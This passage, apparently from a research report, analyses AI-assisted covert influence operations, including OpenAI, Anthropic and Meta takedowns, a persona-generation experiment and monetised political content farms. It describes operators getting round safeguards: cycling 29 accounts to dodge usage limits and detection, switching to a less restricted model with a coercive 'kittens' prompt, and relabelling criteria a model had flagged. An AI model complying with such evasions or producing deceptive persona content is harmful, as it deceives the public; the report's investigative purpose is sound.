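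The operation that defended the alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina is evidence against this expectation. Its Russian-speaking members used ChatGPT to translate articles into Argentinian Spanish, but they still worked with a for-hire operator in Pakistan. One member also used ChatGPT to translate instructions for a colleague there on making the fake accounts convincing. The operation's Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers each, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. Regional news outlets in Argentina published some of its articles, however, and OpenAI therefore rated the operation a low 4 on the Breakout Scale.

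## Two operations built on false fronts, 2026

Like the campaign in Argentina, two operations that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026 reached people mainly through organizations that already had an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark came from Russia and targeted Latin America, partly through a research center with an invented leader. Bogus Bylines came from Iran and offered editors articles by invented journalists. Both used ChatGPT, but neither used it mainly to produce posts in bulk, the use whose savings Musser's cost model measures.

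### A research center with real researchers

The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Russian operators ran it through a persona called Mia Clark. They used her name to hire, pay and direct researchers, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research, and concluded from the available evidence that the staff did not know they were working for Russians.

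OpenAI worked out who was in charge from internal reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT. The reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Someone merely watching the center would have had little reason to write about such things.

Russian operators were hiring people under false pretenses, including Peace Data's freelancers, long before chatbots. Recruits like these write naturally, know whom to call, can defend their employer sincerely, and can't reveal what nobody has told them. But they need wages, and any of them may start asking where the money comes from. Nobody at the Social Research Center seems to have found out, and the operators exposed themselves by using ChatGPT.

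Unwitting staff are also hard to direct, the control problem Jacob Shapiro describes. An operator who can't tell researchers the real purpose of their work may get honest articles about the Indian diaspora, which do nothing to damage Ukraine. The operators may have wanted such articles to build the center a reputation they could use later.

If each article took a researcher a week, one person could have written all 60 in a little over a year. A model could have drafted them for a few dollars. The operators paid salaries anyway, presumably because they wanted people who could approach experts under a real name. The researchers may also have used chatbots, and OpenAI would not necessarily have noticed.

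### Reports to an unknown superior

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write up their work for a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign content. They asked for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but these were a small part of the workload. Darren Linvill told NPR that the "underlings" were using AI as a shortcut, as many people do at work, and that this helped get them caught.

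In some of the reports, the operators exaggerated their successes, much as the Social Design Agency did. They took credit for graffiti in Buenos Aires against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and for an invented story that he had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had already linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence work. Either Dark Clark is part of Politology or its operators claimed someone else's work.

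They also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organization. Employees might do that to follow press coverage of their own group, but rivals might too. OpenAI could not determine whether one organization was behind both.

Any count of producers depends on whether Dark Clark belongs to Politology. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) recounts how 74 leaked documents revealed an outside takeover of Politology. Lautman attributes the takeover to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and journalists who investigated the leak found more than 60 Russian operatives. If Dark Clark belongs to Politology, it is one project of a large, state-controlled producer; otherwise, it is a separate producer of unknown size.

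### How a school event earned a 5

Dark Clark's highest rating came from a hoax in Peru. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in May 2026 from an address that appeared to belong to a regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools reportedly held the events and sent back photographs.

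The Peruvian outlet Extra covered an event at one school, and a Polish report on it followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. According to NPR, OpenAI considered the operation the widest-reaching it had found because a politician had responded to it. The campaign needed very little text because teachers, reporters and a politician spread it without knowing who had started it.

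During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. In Ecuador, the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused the government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. A fake recording of Ukraine's consul insulting Ecuadorians also circulated. Some of the recordings may have used scripts from ChatGPT.

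OpenAI confirmed that the articles about the school event appeared, but the claim that the emails caused the event comes from the operators, who falsely took credit for other things. Denials and fact-checks are also weak evidence that people believed a rumor, since a government may deny a rumor about water during a protest even if few people have heard it. OpenAI previously lowered Stop News's rating of 3 after the partnerships behind it turned out to be fictional. The rating of 5 is better supported because a politician's response is public and easy to check.

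As far as is known, the research center did not contribute to the rating. The stories known to have spread came from fake recordings and impersonations of officials. The recruited researchers made Dark Clark unusually elaborate, but its reach came from unwitting outsiders.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists, each supposedly from a Western country, and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Most of the articles concerned the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of them, published or syndicated by about a dozen outlets. They dated from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after the war began, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

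That is about one article per persona per month. One competent writer could have produced them all, so the operators gained little from the model's speed and more from its English. Linvill thinks that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept.

The same operators had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian for social media, and hardly anyone liked or answered them. But Antoniuk reports that one outlet that carried the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators and the model were the same in both cases, so this comparison is better evidence that distribution matters than a comparison of two unrelated campaigns. However, a follower count doesn't measure readership, and the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

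OpenAI rated Bogus Bylines a 4, which seems high for articles in outlets it described as small to medium. One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site. Anyone can sign up there, and staff do not review posts before publication, so posting is more like using social media than persuading an editor. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, better supports the rating because it published at least 21 articles by four of the personas.

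Hoskins claimed to be an American freelancer, but X's public information about his account showed that he used an Android app from West Asia, and Instagram placed him in Iran. OpenAI thought the operation resembled a commercial firm working for a client but could not identify the firm. If so, it sold publication in real outlets, much like the paid articles on Rybar's list of services.

### An institute filled with other people's work

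OpenAI had exposed another false front six weeks earlier. The International Burke Institute describes itself as an "expert community" in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines a sample of 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its supposed experts. Of these, 34 were copied from elsewhere, often with the wrong author named. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science.

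The institute also listed real people as its experts, including Francis Fukuyama, Noam Chomsky, and at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it, according to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. UNICEF denied being a partner. Meta, which removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to place invented papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

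Its main original product was a "sovereignty index", which scores each country from 0 to 100 on seven kinds of sovereignty and adds up the results. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) lists the top scores as 650.9 for the United States, 649.1 for China, 610.7 for Switzerland and 601.4 for Russia. Putting Russia fourth may have made the index look more honest. The political message was mostly in the accompanying reports, which praised Russia's strength and attacked France, Germany and the EU.

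As far as OpenAI could tell, none of the website's content came from ChatGPT. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and told it to hide signs that they were Russian. But one article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light, which suggests the article was machine-translated.

Most posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of 3. It also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute disputed Le Monde's coverage of the case in an unsigned statement.

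### What limits reach

The three operations can be set beside LKM, the French advertising agency that used Claude to fill its own news sites.

| Operation | Known articles | Who put the stories before an audience | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company | At least 8,913 | Its own websites and X accounts | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Mostly copied | Its own website, social media accounts and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
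| Bogus Bylines | Almost 100 | About a dozen outside outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark | More than 60 from its center, plus a few fakes | Schools, news outlets and a politician | 5 |

LKM published about 90 times as many articles as Bogus Bylines but scored two points lower. Operations that published through other people's institutions spread further than those that relied on their own. This fits what Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said in May 2024: AI helped propagandists with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI has a commercial reason to favor that conclusion, but the ratings are at least consistent with it.

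Part of the pattern, however, follows from how the scale is defined. An operation scores a 4 for media pickup and a 5 for a politician's involvement, so one that targets editors or officials will score higher whenever it succeeds. A network that reached a million people through its own accounts could score lower than a hoax that one politician mentioned. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how stories moved than of how many people they influenced.

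OpenAI also sees some successes more easily than others. Dark Clark's operators listed their successes in reports written with ChatGPT, which investigators could then check. A producer that used ChatGPT only for comments would leave no such list. OpenAI also can't see work done with other companies' models, so Dark Clark may have used more machine-written content than its ChatGPT accounts show.

A rating also reflects an operation's best result, and more attempts make one lucky result more likely. Suppose each hoax has a 2 percent chance of drawing in a politician. A team that tries five has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and a team that tries fifty has about 64 percent. If models let the same staff run fifty hoaxes instead of five, the operation's reach would increase even though each hoax worked no better. Nobody has published how many of Dark Clark's attempts failed,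 so its rating can't show whether the operators were skillful or just persistent.

Bogus Bylines also suggests that the quality of the writing matters. The articles reached the outlets' readers only because the English was good enough for editors to accept. Cheap text made little difference when the operators posted it as comments, but publishable articles gave them access to existing audiences. If Linvill is right, a small producer with weak English can now get into outlets that would have rejected it before.

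## Individuals and small groups

Almost every producer described so far had a government or a paying client behind it. If cheap models spread influence work among more producers, some people should be running operations alone or with a few friends, for their own reasons. Musser's cost model suggests that they could. If a language model wrote a ministry's 120,000 posts a year and one person reviewed every twentieth post, the review would take about 84 hours a year. Documented cases of such operations are harder to find.

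### A model on a home computer

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, tested how well models that run on a good home computer can play political characters. The experiment in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* used three open-weight models and Gemini Nano, a small model that Google builds into Chrome.

Each of the four models played eight personas, defined by a political position, a style, a tone and an instruction such as "disagree". One persona was far-right, aggressive and sarcastic. The models responded to 180 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In each persona, a model wrote two replies per discussion, one to the original post and one to the comment that the poster had found most convincing. This made 11,520 replies (4 models × 8 personas × 180 discussions × 2 replies), with a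 target length of 300 characters. At Marat Burkhard's quota of 135 comments a shift, one Internet Research Agency employee would have needed nearly six months to write that many.

One of the four models, Qwen3, also graded all the replies from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance. The typical average was between 4.1 and 4.3, and none of the replies was a refusal. A second score measured how firmly a reply kept to the persona's ideology:

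score = 0.6 × A + 0.3 × I + 0.1 × M

A is how well the content matches the ideology and I is how strongly worded it is, both from 1 to 5. M is 1 if the reply contains an obvious cue, such as anti-capitalist language from a far-left persona, and 0 otherwise. The models averaged 3.4 to 3.7 when they answered the original post and 3.9 to 4.1 when they rebutted a counterargument. Arguing also raised the share of the far-left and far-right personas' replies that Olejnik counted as extreme, from 42–64 percent, depending on the model, to 69–85 percent.

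The persona affected the scores much more than the model did, so a person working alone loses little by using whichever free model fits on their computer. Olejnik concludes that individuals can now run operations that once required well-resourced teams, and that the remaining obstacle is the effort of assembling the parts.

Olejnik lists five parts of an automated operation: a model, personas, a memory, rules for deciding when to act, and a connection to the platforms that hides where the accounts come from. The experiment tested only the first two. It took place offline and in English, and it did not measure whether the replies would persuade anyone. No person checked the grades Qwen3 gave, although it did not favor its own replies, which got the lowest marks for playing the persona. The study is good evidence that one person can produce the text, but that person would still need accounts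 and an audience.

### People with a cause

In September 2026, Anthropic described several operations that were each run by one person using Claude. One of these people was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, who used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated them, so a single story seemed to have several independent sources. The editor also spread invented allegations against President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025.

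Anthropic gives no total for the editor's articles. The one post that it matched exactly to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. The audience belonged to the state outlets, and DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) treats the case as one of Russian state media finding a use for AI. So one person was producing articles for a large organization. The operation was only partly covert, because Sputnik and RIA Novosti publish under their own names, but the editor hid the fact that the confirming reports all came from the same place.

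Another state-linked operation was also run by one person, who used Claude in a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. The campaign included about 300 fake influencer accounts and testimony ghostwritten for the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

The person most likely to have been an independent producer worked from the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh. This person promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The person used a program to request batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude. About 100 batches produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy.

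Anthropic found no proof that the party paid for or directed any of this. The operation was clearly covert, but the size of its audience is unknown. Anthropic rated it 3 on the Breakout Scale because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but a 2 seems more fitting, since Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

The operator went through 29 Claude accounts, about one for every three or four batches, to get around usage limits and detection. Musser estimates that each new account takes half an hour to two hours to open, which would put the total between 15 and 58 hours. An open-weight model would have avoided this work, so this is another operator who stayed with a hosted model even though switching looked cheaper.

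### Pages that pay their owners

People who post political AI content for money are much easier to find, because they need large audiences and some of them talk about their earnings. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes a Sri Lankan network of Facebook pages and groups that spread anti-migrant messages in Britain and had more than 1.6 million followers. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that the network had 128 pages and groups, and that the man at its center, Geeth Sooriyapura, claims to have earned $300,000. He told reporters that he targets old people "because they are the ones who don't like immigrants", according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). It is unclear how many people work with him.

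The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a man in Pakistan who posts anti-Muslim AI videos for British audiences. He is a devout Muslim and runs other accounts that share verses of the Quran. Videos from one of his Facebook pages had millions of views, and the page earned him around $1,500 a month, half the amount John Mark Dougan said he had for running his fake news sites. The videos are poorly made, and the Bureau compares a clip of the British politician Keir Starmer to a glitchy video game (*AI tools have industrialised divisive content. The barrier to entry has collapsed*). He can post to Facebook without an editor's approval, so he doesn't need the decent English that the Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines needed to get past editors.

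The numbers are even larger on YouTube. Digital Watch's *AI tools enable large-scale monetisation of political misinformation in the UK* (2025) summarizes a study by the non-profit Reset Tech, which found more than 150 channels hostile to Britain's Labour Party. They published over 56,000 videos and had nearly 1.2 billion views in 2025, which would average about 21,000 per video. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used synthetic presenters and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. The Next Web's *AI slop has found politics* describes channels that tell stories of economic collapse in American states run by Democrats. These counts don't show how many people were involved, since one person could run many channels.

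Whether this is covert influence depends on the motive. The owners hide who they are. The BBC found that a page called "Great British People", which claimed to be in Yorkshire, apparently belonged to someone in Sri Lanka, according to Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026). But an influence operation also tries to sway a public, and the man in Pakistan presumably doesn't want Britons to dislike Muslims. By that test his page is not an influence operation, though its readers would see much the same thing if it were. Outsiders often can't tell what the motive is. In *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms*, Full Fact only suspects that platform payments explain a series of fake videos about new British policies.

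An owner like this needs no sponsor because the platform pays. The platform also counts the views itself, so nobody has to exaggerate the results to a client. The owner can drop any subject that viewers ignore, which a propagandist with an assigned message can't do. That freedom probably explains much of the difference between these channels and the small account that posted one of Rybar's tweets and got 57 views. The case still counts against the prediction that small producers would reach few people unless they paid for someone else's audience. Sooriyapura calls himself a "Facebook ads king", so he may have bought some of his followers, but the evidence of real viewers is much stronger here than in most covert campaigns.

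The pages may also supply influence operations with ready-made audiences. "Kenya Watchtower" started out as "Farmtown5", and an owner can sell a page for more once it has attracted 100,000 angry followers.

### Partisans at home

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes 686 accounts on X that supported Republican candidates before the 2024 American elections. The accounts only replied to other people's posts, and padded their replies with remarks about sports. They posted more than 130,000 times in about eight months and got 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or roughly one reaction for every 23 posts. A typical post got several dozen views. In two Republican primaries, the network backed the candidate who lost.

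In June 2024 the operation switched from an OpenAI model to Dolphin, a less restricted model. Its accounts then began posting fragments of the model's instructions, including a promise that kittens would be saved if the model obeyed.

Linvill and Warren thought it highly unlikely that a lone hobbyist ran the network, given the number of accounts, the care in their design and the technical skill involved. They considered a domestic campaign possible or even likely. Their argument from technical skill has weakened since 2024, because the operator in Bangladesh seems to have built an automated production line alone, and models now write much of the software such a system needs.

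Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) found a similar network of at least 400 X accounts that praised officials of the second Trump administration. Alethea, which sells software for detecting such networks, could not identify the operator. Together, the accounts posted about 390 replies a day, mostly on weekdays during American office hours. Three people at Burkhard's quota could have written that many by hand. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation. Alethea later cited a count of more than 1,300 AI-assisted accounts that supported Trump.

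In July 2025 the network's accounts began to contradict each other after the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some accounts defended the decision, while others accused Trump of lying. Alethea thinks the model was matching the mood of the conversations it joined. Two clients with different wishes could also explain the split, but one account had both praised and attacked the television host Rachel Maddow, which makes Alethea's explanation more likely. The posts also included the hashtag #Trump2021 and several misspellings of the press secretary's name, so probably nobody was reviewing them. Skipping review saves the most money in the cost model, but here it seems to have made the operator lose control of the message.

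Both networks were covert influence operations, but neither can be confidently attributed to a small group of partisans. Alethea later found at least 75 accounts using the same technique to reply to posts about drug companies. If the same people ran these accounts, they were probably a contractor. But the technique is easy to copy, so its reuse is only weak evidence that they did.

### Real supporters, supplied words

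Some campaigns don't need fake accounts because they have real supporters. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call one version of this "cyborg propaganda". An organizer sends an instruction through an app, for example to oppose a tax bill. A model turns it into a different message for each supporter, in that person's style, and the supporter posts it with a couple of taps. Software then tracks the reactions and helps the organizer adjust the next instruction.

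Parts of this already exist. LogiVote, a commercial platform, writes a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues also cite GoLaxy, but it is a weaker example because its leaked documents mostly concern invented personas. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how many people take part or how many readers they reach.

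Kunst and colleagues argue that the deception lies in hiding the central direction, so that readers think they are seeing many independent opinions. This fits the definition of an influence operation when the organizer stays hidden, but not when a party openly asks its members to post. They also consider a more favorable view, in which ordinary people pool their influence against elites who dominate the platforms.

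The method mainly helps organizations with many supporters, such as parties and movements. One organizer could direct thousands of genuine accounts, so counting the people who post would make a highly concentrated campaign look scattered.

### Few producers or unseen ones

Of these cases, the Bangladeshi operator is the only clear example of an individual with a political aim, a hidden identity and no known sponsor. Perhaps few people want to run such an operation, since someone with strong opinions can post them under a real name, and maintaining hundreds of fake accounts is tedious. If so, the work that models now do was holding few people back.

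*AI propaganda factories*, Olejnik's summary of his study in TechLetters, offers the opposite explanation, that serious operators will run local models and so AI companies' reports will miss them. This is only partly convincing, because a local model hides how the posts are written, but the accounts still post in public. Linvill and Warren found their network even though it ran Dolphin. But it had been active for about eight months, and they found no sign that X had suspended any of its accounts. A more careful operator might have gone undetected for longer.

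Large totals can also obscure small producers. YouTube told reporters that it had removed more than 2.1 million channels for breaking its rules (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025), but that figure does not show how many belonged to small political producers.

Dozens of networks as small as the 2024 one could easily go undetected on X, but hundreds probably could not. At 40 views a post, the 2024 network had about 5 million views. Matching the views of the anti-Labour YouTube channels would take some 230 networks of that size, with nearly 160,000 accounts in total. Twitter noticed Smaat when it had 88,000 accounts.

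Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If small covert producers are rare | If they are common but unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent searches of the same platform | They find mostly the same networks | They find mostly different ones |
| A random sample of political replies | Few fake accounts outside known networks | Many fake accounts in unknown small networks |
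| Leaked customer lists from sellers of fake accounts | A few large buyers | Many small buyers |

The overlap between two groups' lists of networks can be used to estimate the total number. If one group finds 20 networks, another finds 30, and 15 are on both lists, the total is about 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. If only two are on both lists, it is about 300. This method requires the groups to search independently. The AI companies' searches are not independent, since a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer. Conspicuous networks are also likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

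Meta and YouTube have to know where to send the money for the pages they pay, so they could settle much of the question by checking how many people own the 150 channels and how much each one earns.

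## What platform and AI company takedowns show

Since 2017, platforms have published a good deal about the covert networks they remove, though they rarely say who owns the pages they pay. A takedown report usually gives the number of accounts and the country of origin, and sometimes names the organization behind the network. These reports are the best evidence on whether producers became smaller or more numerous after good language models arrived, but the companies choose what to investigate and publish.

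### Five public records

Meta's series is the longest. It counts networks that broke the rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior and normally gives the number of Facebook accounts, Pages and Instagram accounts in each. The first announcement, in September 2017, concerned the Internet Research Agency. Meta mostly published single announcements until early 2020, then monthly reports until January 2022 and quarterly reports after that. In December 2025 it switched to what it calls semiannual reports, the latest in August 2026. In its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta says it aims to cover these networks comprehensively, but the report mentions eight networks from late 2025 and describes only six.

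Twitter's archive ran from 2018 to 2021 and was more detailed because it included the removed accounts' tweets. Outsiders could count posts as well as accounts, as Musser did for the networks tied to Serbia and Saudi Arabia. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied two China-linked sets from the December 2021 takedowns. The archive ends with those takedowns, so researchers can't use it to compare networks before and after ChatGPT.

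Google's Threat Analysis Group has published quarterly bulletins from 2020 to at least 2025. For each campaign, they list how many YouTube channels and other accounts Google closed. One spam network can open thousands of channels, so the totals are a poor guide to the number of producers.

The AI companies' report series are newer, and both continue. OpenAI began in early 2024 and counts clusters of ChatGPT accounts that each served one operation. Its 2026 reports describe at least nine influence operations, including some involving Chinese police units, firms that sell influence operations and the two false fronts. Anthropic began in March 2025 and publishes only its most notable cases, so it gives no total.

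Adding the companies' takedown series together would count some operations twice. The International Burke Institute appears in reports by both OpenAI and Meta because OpenAI shared its findings with Meta. In late 2025, Meta told OpenAI about a Russian network aimed at Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

### Meta's networks by year

The most convenient list of Meta's cases is the unsigned *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, which has 214 entries from April 2018 to the end of 2025. The table counts them by year, leaving out six duplicates in 2022 and using Meta's own total of 52 for 2021 instead of the dashboard's 45. The last row comes from Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year. The column for firms is a rough count of networks that Meta linked to a marketing, public relations, advertising or technology company.

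| Year | Networks | Linked to a firm | Facebook and Instagram accounts per network | Known use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 0 | | |
| 2019 | 28 | 6 | | |
| 2020 | 61 | 13 | 13 for Peace Data | Editors' faces at Peace Data |
| 2021 | 52 | 8 | | |
| 2022 | 13 | 3 | 65, 366 and over 1,000 in three cases | |
| 2023 | 16 | 3 | | |
| 2024 | 20 | 5 | | News summaries in one network |
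| 2025 | 17 | 0 | Median of 121 in the last quarter | At least 3 of 6 networks in the last quarter |
| First half of 2026 | 12 | 3 | Median of 35 | All 12 networks |

The three account figures for 2022 are for a network in the United States that Meta (2022) removed, the Israeli firm Mind Force, and Cyber Front Z.

The number of networks fell sharply in 2022 and has stayed low. The real fall was probably steeper, because the dashboard is missing networks from the early years. It has no entries for July or September 2019, when Meta announced removals in Thailand, Honduras, Spain and several other countries. Its later counts are more accurate. For example, Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) and *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) each describe three networks, the same number as the dashboard.

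Meta's own totals give a second estimate. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) reports that the company had removed more than 200 networks by December 2022. If 13 of those came in 2022, nearly 190 came earlier, or about 44 a year. From 2022 to 2025 the average was between 16 and 17 a year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, after most of that year's removals, so language models cannot explain the drop.

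A better explanation is that domestic operations stopped appearing in Meta's reports. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) reports that most of the 2021 networks targeted their own countries, and Nimmo and Agranovich found that only about a third of all networks until then had aimed solely at foreigners. None of the 12 networks in the August 2026 report aimed only at its own country. Anthropic found domestic operations in Kenya and Bangladesh at about the same time, so they have not stopped. Meta may be looking for them less, or publishing fewer of those it finds.

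The share of networks involving firms has stayed just under a fifth, with 27 of the dashboard's 142 entries up to 2021 and 14 of the 78 since. The true share may be higher, because Meta often could not identify the producer. Firms are more common among the biggest advertisers. The dashboard records $22.7 million in ad spending by 156 operations, and the ten biggest spenders account for about two thirds of it. Nine of those ten involved firms, and seven date from before 2022.

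### What the 12 networks of 2026 have in common

Meta reported 12 networks in the first half of 2024 and the same number two years later, but by then every network used generative AI in some form. Meta counts even a generated profile photo, so models did not necessarily do most of the work in every network. In some cases they did a lot. An Israeli operation, probably working for several clients, used a model to write comments that fitted each post, and had clusters of automated accounts publish them under its main accounts' posts. Its operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child".

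That one operation had 1,259 of the 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the 12 networks, nearly three quarters. Half of the networks had 35 accounts or fewer. Three networks had nearly three quarters of the roughly 780,000 followers Meta lists, and one of the three used only 14 accounts. Those accounts ran 24 Pages, most of them aimed at France and French-speaking Africa. The network spent about $21,400 on advertisements, including patriotic ones without political content, and then showed political posts to the people it had attracted. If every follower came from the advertisements, each cost about 11 cents. The follower totals are approximate because some people may follow several Pages and some followers may be fake.

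A network that Meta linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria had a much smaller audience. It had 88 accounts and ran news sites for ten countries, using a language model to write a different version of the news for each site. Its Instagram accounts had about 500 followers in total. Meta does not say whether anyone paid for the operation. The case is close to that of the lone producer that is possible under Musser's cost model, and it fits the prediction that such producers will publish a lot and reach few people.

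The number of networks is also a poor guide to the number of producers. Six of the 12 came from Russia, and three of those six were the work of the Social Design Agency or ANO Dialog, the state-linked organization that American prosecutors had connected to Doppelgänger. After years of removals, the people behind Doppelgänger split their work into smaller campaigns with different targets and methods, which can look like the work of several small Russian producers in a list of networks. ANO Dialog and Doppelgänger had even hired the same contractor.

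Meta's report also describes a supplier in Pakistan that a count of networks would miss. It mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, enough for more than 16,000 networks of 35 accounts each. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks the plan was to store them until they looked old enough to be convincing. Meta discusses the accounts in its chapter on fraud, so the buyers may have been mostly scammers, but a supplier of this size could also serve a very large number of small propagandists.

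### Nine cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Case | Users Anthropic identified | Apparent sponsor | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | One Russian speaker | Russian state | 4 |
| Russian state media | Four people | Russian state | None given |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | One account at each | Iranian state | 3 |
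| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One person | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | One person | None found | 3 |
| Iranian exile opposition | At least four people | People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran | 2 |
| LKM Company | One account | Unconfirmed clients | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim | One account | Unconfirmed clients | 2 |
| Political tweets in Kenya | One person | Unconfirmed | 1 |

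Most cases involved a single user, but many of those users worked for large organizations. The Russian speaker in the Central African Republic helped run Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, created and funded in 2017. Anthropic identified this person as a local coordinator for Politology. Besides scripts and posts, Claude wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also wrote the political criteria the operators used to score the staff's articles, and recommended which staff to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

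At the radio station, people still wrote and the model did part of the supervising, which may help a sponsor with its principal-agent problem. Organizational theory suggested a different use, in which the model replaces the writers and their supervisors have less to do.

The Iranian users had Claude write doctrine manuals, lists of targets and plans for a ministry, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed an office full of staff. Yet one of the institutions, in Mashhad, also ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists rewrote material from the security services. The models supplemented a large staff there, as they apparently did in the Chinese police.

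The other Russian state-media users worked much like the Moldovan editor. One was a contractor who wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and a Telegram channel that posed as independent. Another worked for a state broadcaster and used Claude for captions and voice-over scripts, at least one of which went on air. Anthropic found that influence operations reached the most real people when state media carried the content on radio or television. Most other content drew little or no genuine engagement.

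The Iranian exile case is the hardest to rate by reach. The users had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. A rating of 2 is not very informative about an operation that aimed to win the trust of a few dozen people inside Iran.

Anthropic banned some of these users before they had built an audience, which partly explains the low ratings. It also cannot see what happens to the material once users publish it elsewhere.

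### Scoring the 2023 forecast

Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, reviewed evidence up to November 2025 on nine influence operations, including CopyCop, Doppelgänger and Spamouflage. Its report, *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), concluded that AI had let the operations produce more content faster, but that the quality remained low and few real people engaged with it. For example, a Chinese network that Graphika calls Falsos Amigos used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to spread rewritten articles from the state broadcaster CGTN, and some of the pictures still had CGTN's logo.

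Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's judgment on reach is less certain for video. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had published more than 4,500 videos by 2023 and drawn 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 a video. They count it as a failure because hardly any real people seemed to comment. Some of the views may have been artificial, but many people watch videos without commenting.

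Takedown reports are also a weak basis for judging quality, because investigators often identify AI content by its mistakes and the operations they expose therefore include a lot of bad work. The Iranian articles that got past human editors under invented bylines were not exposed until October 2026, and then partly because the writers had used ChatGPT.

With those reservations, the review and the takedown record allow a partial score for what Goldstein and colleagues expected in January 2023.

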